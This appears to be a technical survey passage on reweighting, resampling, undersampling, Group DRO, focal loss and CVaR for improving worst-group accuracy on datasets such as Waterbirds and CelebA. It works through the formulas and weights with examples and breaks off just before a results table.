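# Reweighting, undersampling and focal loss for rare or hard training examples, and when they help under distribution shift

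## Rare groups, shifted test data, and weighting by label or by group

A classifier learns from labeled examples to assign a label to an input, such as "waterbird" to a photograph. Training data often contain fewer examples of some kinds than of others. A classifier can score well on average and still fail on rare or hard kinds, and it fails more often if those kinds are more common in use than in training. One family of remedies changes how much, or how often, each training example counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss on an example by a weight, resampling draws rare examples more often, and undersampling discards common ones. These methods usually treat an example according to its label or a finer group it belongs to. Focal loss and CVaR, which are in the same family, depend on the model's current loss on the example.

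### Average accuracy and the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, ERM looks for the model f that makes

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Every example carries the same weight, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data also makes up 1% of the terms in the sum.

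Research on rare examples divides the data by attribute as well as by label. An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph. A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts the label from the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but wrong on every waterbird over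 land and every landbird over water. A trained network does better than this rule but tends to err on the same kinds of image. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, by ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group.

Such a failure barely lowers average accuracy because the group is so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. If a network misclassifies 40% of them, average accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point when each group is weighted by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues do.

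Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups between training and use. Worst-group accuracy is useful when nobody knows what the new proportions will be, because it is a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. If group g makes up a share β_g of the examples in use and the model's accuracy on it is A_g, overall accuracy is Σ_g β_g A_g, which cannot fall below the lowest A_g. The bound covers only the groups that someone has defined, and it assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

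### The datasets and their groups

Four datasets recur in this literature. The counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), with a correction to the Waterbirds counts.

| Dataset | Training examples in each group | Total | Share of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56; waterbird on water 1,057 | 4,795 | 1.2% |
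| CelebA | not blond, female 71,629; not blond, male 66,874; blond, female 22,880; blond, male 1,387 | 162,770 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction without negation 57,498, with negation 11,158; entailment 67,376 and 1,521; neutral 66,630 and 1,992 | 206,175 | 0.7% |
| CivilComments (four-group version) | non-toxic, no identity 148,186; non-toxic, identity 90,337; toxic, identity 17,784; toxic, no identity 12,731 | 269,038 | 4.7% |

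Waterbirds is a semi-synthetic dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs sorted by species and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Its makers controlled the pasting, so they could split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. This gives enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such control is not always possible. A validation set drawn at random from skewed data would also be skewed, and choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy would be noisier.

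CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the hair is blond, and the attribute is whether the dataset records the person as male or female. *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 paper on training without group labels, counts dark-haired women among the minority groups because they go against the correlation between being female and being blond, even though they are the largest of the four groups defined by label and attribute.

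In MultiNLI, the input is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Crowdworkers tended to use these words when writing contradictions. As a result, 76.1% of the second sentences with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of those without.

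CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The attributes are mentions of eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. Combining each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The four-group version in the table only records whether a comment mentions any of the eight, and its smallest group is far less rare than the smallest groups in the other datasets. Worst-group scores on CivilComments therefore depend on which set of groups is used.

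Idrissi and colleagues mislabel the groups in Waterbirds, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water, 184 waterbirds on land, 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 landbirds on water. In the original Group DRO paper, the group of 56 is waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) agrees with the original, listing the groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, with landbirds as class 0 and waterbirds as class 1. The mistaken table swaps both the bird names and the background names, so it still shows 95% of each bird on its usual background, and checking that figure alone does not reveal the error. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) repeats the mistake. The weights are unaffected because they depend only on the counts, but the class imbalance is reversed. In fact, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

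Some of the labels are also wrong. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that several landbird species are labeled as waterbirds because of similar names, and that some background scenes already contained birds. The labeling error seems to persist, since a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so a script that matched parts of names probably caused the error.

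It is harder to say how much this affects scores. *MaskTune* reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM after cleaning the data, compared with 60% in the original paper, but the two results come from different training runs as well as different data. Idrissi and colleagues, whose image counts match the uncleaned dataset, got 85.5% from ERM after tuning it for worst-group accuracy, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the cleaning.

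### Kinds of subpopulation shift

Proportions can change in several ways, and a weight that corrects one change may do nothing for another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate four kinds. They treat an input x as made up of core features, which determine the label (the bird), and an attribute a (the background). Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

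P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

They assume that the factor for the core features is the same in training and in use, but that the factor for the attribute or the label can shift. Each kind of shift occurs alone in at least one dataset in their collection.

| Kind of shift | What differs between training and test | Dataset with only this shift |
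|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | In training the attribute is much more common with one label than overall; in the test data it is not | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
| Attribute imbalance | In training one attribute value is much rarer than another within the same label; in the test data they are equally common | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) |
| Class imbalance | In training one label is much rarer than another; in the test data they are equally common | MIMICNotes (predicting death from clinical notes) |
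| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values never occur in training and do occur in the test data | Living17 (animal classes with new subclasses) |

Real datasets combine these problems. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance; CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance; and CivilComments as having attribute imbalance and class imbalance. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses older terms and also finds a mix in Waterbirds, probably of covariate shift (a change in the inputs) and label shift (a change in the frequency of the labels).

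MultiNLI is less clear-cut. Sagawa and colleagues chose it as an example of a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues mark it as attribute imbalance only. The counts support both descriptions. Negation words occur in just 7% of the second sentences, which is a large imbalance, and they are 2.3 times as common among contradictions as in the whole set. In CelebA, which Yang and colleagues do mark as a spurious correlation, women are only 1.6 times as common among blond faces as in the whole set. These ratios are a crude version of the definition because they ignore the core features, but they suggest the marks are a rough guide to the dominant shift.

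### The importance-weighting identity

The case for weighting rests on a short piece of algebra, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace through a long list of applications. Write z for an example, meaning an input together with its label. Training examples come from a distribution p_train, and the model will meet examples from p_test. The loss that matters is the average under p_test:

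E_test[ℓ(z)] = Σ_z p_test(z) ℓ(z)

Multiply and divide each term by p_train(z):

E_test[ℓ(z)] = Σ_z p_train(z) · [p_test(z) / p_train(z)] · ℓ(z) = E_train[w(z) ℓ(z)]

with w(z) = p_test(z) / p_train(z). An average over training data, with each loss multiplied by the target probability over the training probability, has the same expected value as an average over test data. The same weights can correct a validation score, which matters for model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point on held-out data.

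The division requires p_train(z) to be above zero wherever p_test(z) is, so the training data must cover the target distribution. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity of the test distribution with respect to the training distribution. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) includes it in its definition of distributionally robust training. Attribute generalization breaks the condition. NICO++, an image dataset in *Change is Hard*, has groups with no training images, and reweighting the other images cannot make up for the missing ones.

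For groups the identity becomes simpler. Let group g have share α_g in training and β_g in use, and suppose that the examples within each group follow the same distribution in both. Everything in the ratio except the shares then cancels:

w_g = β_g / α_g

If label frequencies change between training and test but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, each example's weight is p_test(y) / p_train(y), which depends only on the label. The Waterbirds dataset violates that assumption because 95% of its waterbird pictures show water in training, but only half do in the test set.

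Several things can go wrong when the identity is used to train a model. The shares β_g may be unknown. The weighted average is correct in expectation but can be erratic when a few examples carry very large weights, and Kimura and Hino describe it as numerically unstable in small samples. One common fix raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls all weights toward 1. Another replaces the ratio with p_test / ((1 − λ) p_train + λ p_test), which can never exceed 1/λ. Both make the estimates steadier but add some bias. The identity also concerns only the value of an average loss. A model with enough capacity to fit every training example can bring that average close to zero under any positive weights, and the identity does not determine which of the many well-fitting models training will reach.

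### Reweighting, resampling, undersampling and Group DRO

Suppose all K groups are equally common in the target population, so each has a target share of 1/K. If group g has n_g of the n training examples, its training share is n_g/n, and the identity gives each of its examples the weight (1/K)/(n_g/n) = n/(K n_g).

Reweighting puts this number into the training objective:

(1/n) Σ_i w_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), with w_i = n / (K n_g) for an example in group g

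Papers scale the weights differently. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, use n/n_g, while the paper by Zhai and colleagues uses 1/(K n_g), without the factor 1/n in front. A constant factor doesn't change where the weighted loss is minimized, but it does change the size of each training step and the balance against any regularization penalty. Weighting by label uses the same formula with classes in place of groups. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, add an exponent from 0 to 2, where 0 gives ERM and 1 gives the full inverse frequency, and they often found values other than 1 useful.

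Resampling leaves the loss alone and changes the draw. At each step it picks example i with probability

π_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j = 1 / (K n_g)

so that every group turns up equally often. The expected loss of a draw is Σ_i π_i ℓ_i, which equals the reweighted objective above. The noise is different, however. A minibatch is the handful of examples behind one training step. With 128 images per minibatch, the size that the Group DRO paper used for Waterbirds, reweighting meets on average 1.5 waterbirds on land, each with a large weight, and 22% of minibatches contain none. Resampling by group puts about 32 of them in each minibatch, with many repeats from the same 56 photographs.

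Undersampling finds the size m of the smallest group, keeps m examples at random from every group and trains on that subset S by ordinary ERM:

(1/(K m)) Σ_{i in S} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Idrissi and colleagues draw the subset once, before training starts, and never use the discarded examples. Averaged over the random choice of subset, the training objective again equals the group-balanced objective. All three methods therefore have the same expected objective, so any difference in their performance must come from noise, the amount of data each one uses, or how the model fits its training set.

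Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, does without a fixed target. It minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_f max_g L_g(f), where L_g(f) is the average loss on group g

This protects against every mixture of the groups at once, because a mixture Σ_g q_g L_g is largest when all of its weight sits on the group with the highest loss. Switching abruptly between worst groups would make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group and alternate two updates. In the form that Zhai and colleagues give, the weights change as

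q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g), followed by division by the sum of all q_g

The model then takes a gradient step on Σ_g q_g L_g, which gives each example in group g a weight of q_g/n_g. The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. At η = 0.01, the default in the original code, a group whose loss stays one unit above another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step, or a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. Idrissi and colleagues set η to 0.1, which produces the same factor in ten steps.

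An optional adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before the comparison, to account for the wider gap expected between training and test loss in small groups. With C = 2, which performed best in validation on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land.

For convex losses, Group DRO is nearly equivalent to training with well-chosen fixed weights. The Group DRO paper proves that some fixed mixture of groups exists for which the robust solution also minimizes the weighted loss. This can fail for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. In the paper's counterexample, which has two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the robust problem first, so weighting by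 inverse group frequency remains a heuristic.

### The weights on Waterbirds

Waterbirds has 4,795 training examples. Weighting by group gives each example a weight of 4,795/(4 n_g), where n_g is the number of training examples in its group. Weighting by label gives each landbird a weight of 4,795/(2 × 3,682) and each waterbird a weight of 4,795/(2 × 1,113).

| Group | Images | Group weight | Images × group weight | Label weight | Images × label weight |
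|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1,199 | 0.65 | 2,278 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 1,199 | 0.65 | 120 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1,199 | 2.15 | 121 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 1,199 | 2.15 | 2,277 |

With group weights, all four groups contribute equally. The weighted accuracy of the rule that predicts the label from the background falls from 95% to 50%, which is chance, so the background by itself no longer lowers the training loss.

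Label weights balance waterbirds against landbirds but don't make the background any less informative. All birds with the same label get the same weight regardless of background, so 95% of the weight in each class stays on the usual background, and predicting the label from the background alone is still 95% accurate. A water background even becomes a stronger sign of a waterbird, since waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds before weighting and 95% after it. Label weighting raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1 to 2.15, but it lowers the weight of landbirds on water, the other group that contradicts the correlation, to 0.65. Undersampling by label has the same limitation. It keeps 1,113 birds of each kind, of which about 56 landbirds and exactly 56 waterbirds have the unusual background.

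Undersampling by group removes the correlation, but it keeps only 56 images from each of four groups, 224 in all, and discards the other 4,571. Group weights keep every image, but they add less information than 4,571 extra images normally would, because 56 images carry a quarter of the total weight. The effective sample size, by a standard measure, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is about 650.

These group weights also assume that all four groups will be equally common in the test data. Suppose instead that landbirds remain the majority, but each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The identity then gives weights of about 0.53 for birds on their usual background and 10 for birds on the unusual one. Compared with the group weights, these count waterbirds on land less than half as much and landbirds on water about 1.5 times as much. Both sets of weights remove the correlation between bird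 and background, but they assume different proportions of waterbirds in the test data.

How much label weighting can achieve depends on the dataset. MultiNLI has almost equal numbers of its three labels, so label weights differ from 1 by less than 0.3%, and label weighting is almost the same as ERM. In CelebA, blond men get a label weight of 3.4 because blond hair is uncommon, which is part of the way to their group weight of 29. In the four-group CivilComments, toxic comments have a label weight of 4.4, between the group weights of 3.8 and 5.3 for toxic comments with and without an identity term, so label weighting comes close to group weighting without identity annotations. A good result for label weights on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that they would help on Waterbirds.

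### Conflicting names

Authors use the same names for different procedures, so readers comparing results across papers need to check what each method does. Madras and Zemel use "undersampling" to mean drawing a new set of n examples every epoch (one pass of training), with probability inversely proportional to the frequency of the label. No example is permanently lost, so this is resampling. The "reweighting" of Idrissi and colleagues is also resampling, because it changes the probability of drawing an example and leaves its loss unweighted. The "upweighting" baseline in the Group DRO paper is resampling too, because it samples every group with equal probability.

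| Paper | Name in the paper | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and Zemel | Label undersampling | Resampling by label |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Reweighting, RWY and RWG | Resampling by label (RWY) or by group (RWG) |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Subsampling, SUBY and SUBG | Undersampling by label (SUBY) or by group (SUBG) |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Upweighting | Resampling by group |
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | Reweighting | Reweighting by group |

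This confusion over terms can reverse a conclusion. The method called "undersampling" in the experiments of Madras and Zemel did badly, but it did not discard data, so a reader who takes the name literally would wrongly count the result against discarding data. Similarly, the paper by Idrissi and colleagues compares "reweighting" with "subsampling", but by these it means resampling and undersampling, so the comparison doesn't show how weighting the loss itself would have performed.

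## Focal loss and CVaR: weighting examples by their loss

Focal loss and CVaR don't need group labels. They compute weights from the ordinary labels and the model's current predictions, so an example's weight changes during training. Madras and Zemel call both methods adaptive because they are meant to identify, during training, the examples on which the model performs worst.

### Focal loss and its gradient

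Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed the loss for detectors that check about 100,000 candidate locations in an image, nearly all of them background. A network soon classifies most of the background correctly, but each easy location keeps a small cross-entropy loss, and the sum of these small losses can swamp the few locations that contain an object. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

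FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p

p is again the probability of the correct label, and γ ≥ 0 controls how quickly easy examples lose weight. At γ = 0 the formula is plain cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which makes the loss 100 times smaller than cross-entropy at p = 0.9 but at most 4 times smaller when p is 0.5 or less.

Training follows the gradient, though, and the factor itself varies with p, so the factor alone is not the weight an example receives. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p. The product rule gives, for focal loss,

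dFL/dp = −(1 − p)^γ / p + γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Dividing this by −1/p gives the ratio of the two gradients:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Both losses depend on the network's parameters only through p, so the ratio of their gradients is the same for every parameter. At each step, focal loss therefore weights each example's gradient by g(p).

| p | Loss factor (1 − p)², γ = 2 | Gradient ratio g(p), γ = 2 |
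|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

At p = 0.9, focal loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy, but its gradient is only about 35 times smaller. Its gradient exceeds that of cross-entropy only when p is below about 0.30. The difference peaks at 22% near p = 0.10, then shrinks toward zero as p falls further. Focal loss therefore works almost entirely by reducing the weight of easy examples, and it treats confidently wrong predictions much as cross-entropy does.

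Lin and colleagues trained with −α_t(1 − p)^γ log p, where α_t is a class weight (unrelated to the α of CVaR below), because it was slightly more accurate than the form without α_t. Their version of focal loss therefore includes some weighting by label. They also found that other functions that reduce the loss on easy examples worked equally well.

### What focal loss does to predicted probabilities

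A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) report in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that networks trained with focal loss are already very well calibrated, unlike those trained with cross-entropy. They got their best results by combining focal loss with temperature scaling, which divides the network's pre-softmax outputs by a single constant fitted on validation data.

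The mathematics of the loss seems to point the other way. Take a problem with two labels and a kind of input whose first label is correct with true probability q. A model that gives this label probability p has expected loss q·FL(p) + (1 − q)·FL(1 − p). With cross-entropy in place of FL, the minimum is at p = q, so the model learns the true probability. With focal loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

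q / (1 − q) = [g(1 − p) / (1 − p)] / [g(p) / p]

A model that perfectly minimizes focal loss with γ = 2 is badly underconfident. It outputs 0.60 when the true probability is 0.75, 0.70 when it is 0.91, and 0.90 when it is 0.997. It still picks the more likely label, because its output is above 0.5 exactly when the true probability is.

The calculation and the experiments are compatible because the calculation assumes unlimited data, while the experiments use finite datasets. A large network trained with cross-entropy on finite data tends to become overconfident on new data, and focal loss offsets this by making its probabilities less extreme. How well the two errors cancel depends on γ and on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been, which may be why Mukhoti and colleagues also provide a procedure for choosing γ. A model that is unlikely to overfit could be less calibrated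 with focal loss than without it. *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (2024) offers a different explanation, linking better calibration to lower curvature.

In the two-label calculation with γ = 2, the true log-odds are close to 2.7 times the model's log-odds for every output between 0.5 and 0.9, so temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant, can undo nearly all of the distortion. But it cannot correct each group separately, so a rare group may remain overconfident even when the validation set as a whole looks calibrated.

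### CVaR as a worst case and as a threshold

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes it as the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the training distribution P. A distribution Q is such a subpopulation if P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′ for some distribution Q′ and some β ≥ α.

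For N training examples with losses ℓ_i, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write this as

CVaR_α = max over q of Σ_i q_i ℓ_i, with Σ_i q_i = 1 and 0 ≤ q_i ≤ 1/(αN)

The cap on q_i prevents all the weight from going to one example. The maximum puts as much weight as the cap allows on the example with the highest loss, then on the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 1.

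The second form gives the same number by minimizing over a threshold η:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/(αN)) Σ_i max(ℓ_i − η, 0) }

This form is easier to optimize because training can minimize over η and the model's parameters together instead of solving a maximization inside a minimization.

Suppose five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, and α = 0.4. Each example's weight is capped at 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so the two examples with the highest losses get a weight of 0.5 each, and CVaR is (1.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.0. The ordinary mean is 0.94. In the threshold form, η = 1.0 gives 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0, and any other η between 0.4 and 1.0 gives the same value. The result is higher outside that range, such as 2.1 at η = 0.2 and 2.5 at η = 2. With α = 1, CVaR is the mean. With α = 0.2, all the weight goes to one example, and CVaR is the maximum loss, 3.0.

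By definition, if CVaR at α = 0.4 is 2.0, no subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of the data has an average loss above 2.0, even if nobody has defined it as a group. For this guarantee to cover rare groups, though, α has to be very small. With α = 0.1, the bound on the average loss for waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, is 8.6 times the CVaR, because in the worst case the group accounts for all the loss in the tail.

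A small α is also hard to use with minibatches. The usual shortcut is to compute CVaR within each minibatch, which underestimates it on average. In the five-loss example, where the true CVaR is 2.0, minibatches of one give an average of 0.94, which is the plain mean, and minibatches of two drawn with replacement give 1.47. Levy and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for minibatches of size n. With α = 0.012 and 128 images, αn is only about 1.5, so the bound is weak. It may also be too pessimistic, since the gap was negligible even with minibatches of 10 when they trained linear models on digits and ImageNet.

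### The two methods on the same five losses

If the five losses are cross-entropies, the corresponding probabilities are p = exp(−ℓ), and g(p) gives the focal weights. The table rescales each method's weights to add up to 100%. It also includes two other worst-case objectives, χ² and exponential tilting, each with its strength set so that the worst example gets half the weight.

| Loss | p | Ordinary training | Focal, γ = 2 | CVaR, α = 0.4 | χ² | Exponential tilting |
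|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 20% | 4% | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 20% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 21% | 17% |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 20% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Before rescaling, the focal weights are 0.03, 0.09, 0.29, 0.86 and 1.19. Focal loss and CVaR give similar weights here because both multiply each example's gradient by a factor that depends on its loss. With η fixed at its best value, CVaR is ordinary training on the loss max(ℓ − η, 0)/α, so the factor is 1/α for examples with loss above η and 0 for those below. The focal loss factor changes smoothly with the loss instead of jumping at a threshold.

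Unlike the focal multiplier, the CVaR threshold depends on the other examples. If training halves all five losses, the CVaR weights stay the same, but g(p) for the fourth example drops from 0.86 to 0.39. If only the third loss changes, rising from 0.4 to 2.0, CVaR shifts the fourth example's entire weight to the third, while the fourth's focal multiplier stays the same. Focal loss also doesn't bound the loss of any subpopulation. Its average over the five examples is 0.63, below even the ordinary mean.

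Like CVaR, the χ² and exponentially tilted objectives maximize a weighted average loss over a restricted set of weights, but their weights increase gradually with the loss, as in focal loss. The χ² objective limits or penalizes the squared distance of the weights from equality, (1/2N) Σ_i (Nq_i − 1)², which makes each weight proportional to max(ℓ_i − η, 0) for some threshold η. Easy examples can get zero weight if the constraint is loose enough. Exponential tilting penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, which makes the weights proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), so they never reach zero. A smaller τ puts more of the weight on the largest losses.

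Duchi and Namkoong place all three worst-case objectives in one family with an exponent k, which is 1 for Kullback–Leibler, 2 for χ² and infinity for CVaR. For k above 1, the objective is a threshold plus a multiple of the power mean of the losses' excess over it, with exponent k/(k − 1). This mean is the ordinary average for CVaR and the root mean square for χ². Lower values of k give more influence to extreme losses. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) also describe focal loss as an interpolation between average and maximum loss, although this is true only of its relative weights.

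### Why the guarantee may not change the classifier

CVaR bounds the average loss of a subpopulation, but users of a classifier usually care about errors. The 0-1 loss counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of the examples. If e is at least α, the worst share α consists entirely of errors and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller, the worst share contains all the errors and some correct predictions, so CVaR is e/α. Altogether

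CVaR_α = min(1, e/α)

CVaR ranks classifiers with error rates below α in the same order as plain error does, and it gives the same score to all classifiers with error rates above α.

On Waterbirds, choosing a model by the CVaR of its error can favor the wrong one. The rule that predicts the label from the background is wrong on 5% of the training images, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.50. A classifier that is wrong on 6% of each group would have a CVaR of 0.60. The background rule would therefore be chosen, although its worst-group accuracy is 0% and the classifier's is 94%.

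*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result about training against the worst reweighting of the data within a fixed f-divergence, a class of distances between distributions that includes χ² and Kullback–Leibler. For 0-1 loss, the worst-case risk increases with the ordinary error rate until the risk reaches 1. Every error has the same loss and the weights can shift to any misclassified example, so this risk depends on how many errors there are, not on which examples are wrong. Tuning hyperparameters by worst-case risk will therefore select the model with the lowest error on the original distribution.

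Two further theorems cover cross-entropy, which training normally uses instead of 0-1 loss. The first assumes that the model can represent any function, that the training distribution is known exactly, and that f is differentiable, which excludes CVaR. Under these assumptions, worst-case training has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. The second theorem applies to finite data and to models with a single real-valued output, including neural networks for two-class problems. For these models, any stationary point of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, whose gradient is the original gradient times a nondecreasing function of the loss. Focal loss almost fits this description, since g(p) grows with the loss until p falls to about 0.10.

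The five losses show that a steeper loss can improve the objective without correcting any prediction. Reducing the largest loss from 3.0 to 1.0 halves CVaR from 2.0 to 1.0. In a two-label problem, however, a loss of 1.0 means the correct label has probability 0.37, so both of the worst examples are still misclassified.

Loss-based weighting can still change a classifier. A model too simple to represent the best boundary has to accept some errors to avoid others, and a steeper loss can change which errors it makes. For networks that fit every training example, the outcome depends on how the example weights affect training in the long run. The theorems show only that robustness to arbitrary reweighting isn't by itself a reason to expect a classifier to do better on a particular rare group.

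This result no longer holds if all examples in a group must share one weight. The weights can't then move to errors wherever they occur, and a classifier whose errors are concentrated in one group does worse than one whose errors are spread out. Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, grouping the data by class, and on four of them also by subcategories hidden inside merged classes. They scored each model by its error under the worst change in group proportions within a fixed limit on divergence. With subcategories, weighting individual examples was worse than ordinary training on all four datasets, while weighting groups was better on all four. On the letter-recognition data, this error was 52.1% for ordinary training, 60.1% with example weights and 43.0% with group weights. The comparison favors the group method, because the score uses the same groups, divergence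 and limit as that method's training objective. On unshifted data, group weighting raised the error on the letters from 17.5% to 34.2%.

Pethick and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial perturbations. Accuracy on the worst class under attack was 23.5% with ordinary adversarial training, 23.7% with adaptive weights on individual examples and 32.0% with adaptive weights on classes. A version of CVaR applied to class losses reached 24.4%, so sharing weights within a class did not by itself produce the larger gain.

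The pessimistic conclusion also does not apply to regression when the training loss is the loss that matters in use, as it often is. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which data come from several hidden groups with different means, and the task is to choose a single estimate under squared error. Ordinary training gives the overall mean. As α approaches 0, the CVaR estimate approaches the point that minimizes the largest distance to any group mean. If 90% of the data center on 0 and 10% center on 10, the estimate moves from 1 to 5, without using group labels.

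Their classification simulation is less informative about error rates. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points with 10% of the labels flipped, using divergences from the same family, then rotated the true boundary in the test data. The robust models had a higher average loss without rotation and a lower one under large rotations. But they measured hinge loss, which keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. A model could reduce this loss by making less confident predictions, even if it made just as many mistakes.

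### Rare, difficult and mislabeled examples

Weighting by loss is meant to help rare groups, so it works best when high loss is a sign of rarity. Madras and Zemel found some evidence of this link in COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs with detailed annotations. They used the annotations to pick out images in which an object appears without its usual surroundings, such as an airplane photographed from inside with no sky in view, or in which the surroundings appear without the object. For nearly all of the 171 object and background categories, an ordinary classifier had a higher average loss on these images. But this doesn't show that most high-loss images are unusual in this way.

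Some examples are difficult for any model. If 70% of people give a blurry photograph one label and 30% another, even a perfect model has an average cross-entropy of 0.61 on such photographs, and 1.20 on those with the less common label. CVaR may keep selecting these cases, since its subpopulations can depend on the label as well as the input. Extra weight won't make their labels predictable, and it leaves less weight for a rare group that the model could still learn.

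Wrong labels cause a more serious problem, because a model that has learned the right answer will have a high loss on them. If a share ε of the examples is mislabeled and these have the highest losses, they receive ε/α of the CVaR weight. With 2% wrong labels, that is 20% of the weight at α = 0.1 and 100% at α = 0.02. Lowering α to protect a smaller group therefore makes the method more sensitive to annotation errors. Focal loss is less extreme because it raises the gradient of an example by at most 22%, but it also reduces the weight of the easy, correctly labeled examples that would otherwise counterbalance the errors. Lin and colleagues contrast it with robust losses such as the Huber loss, which reduce the influence of large errors.

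*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong labels affect related methods by flipping training labels at random. AFR retrains the last layer of a network with more weight on high-loss examples. POTER, the paper's own method, gives more weight to training images that are similar to a reference set from the rare groups, without using the loss to choose them. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

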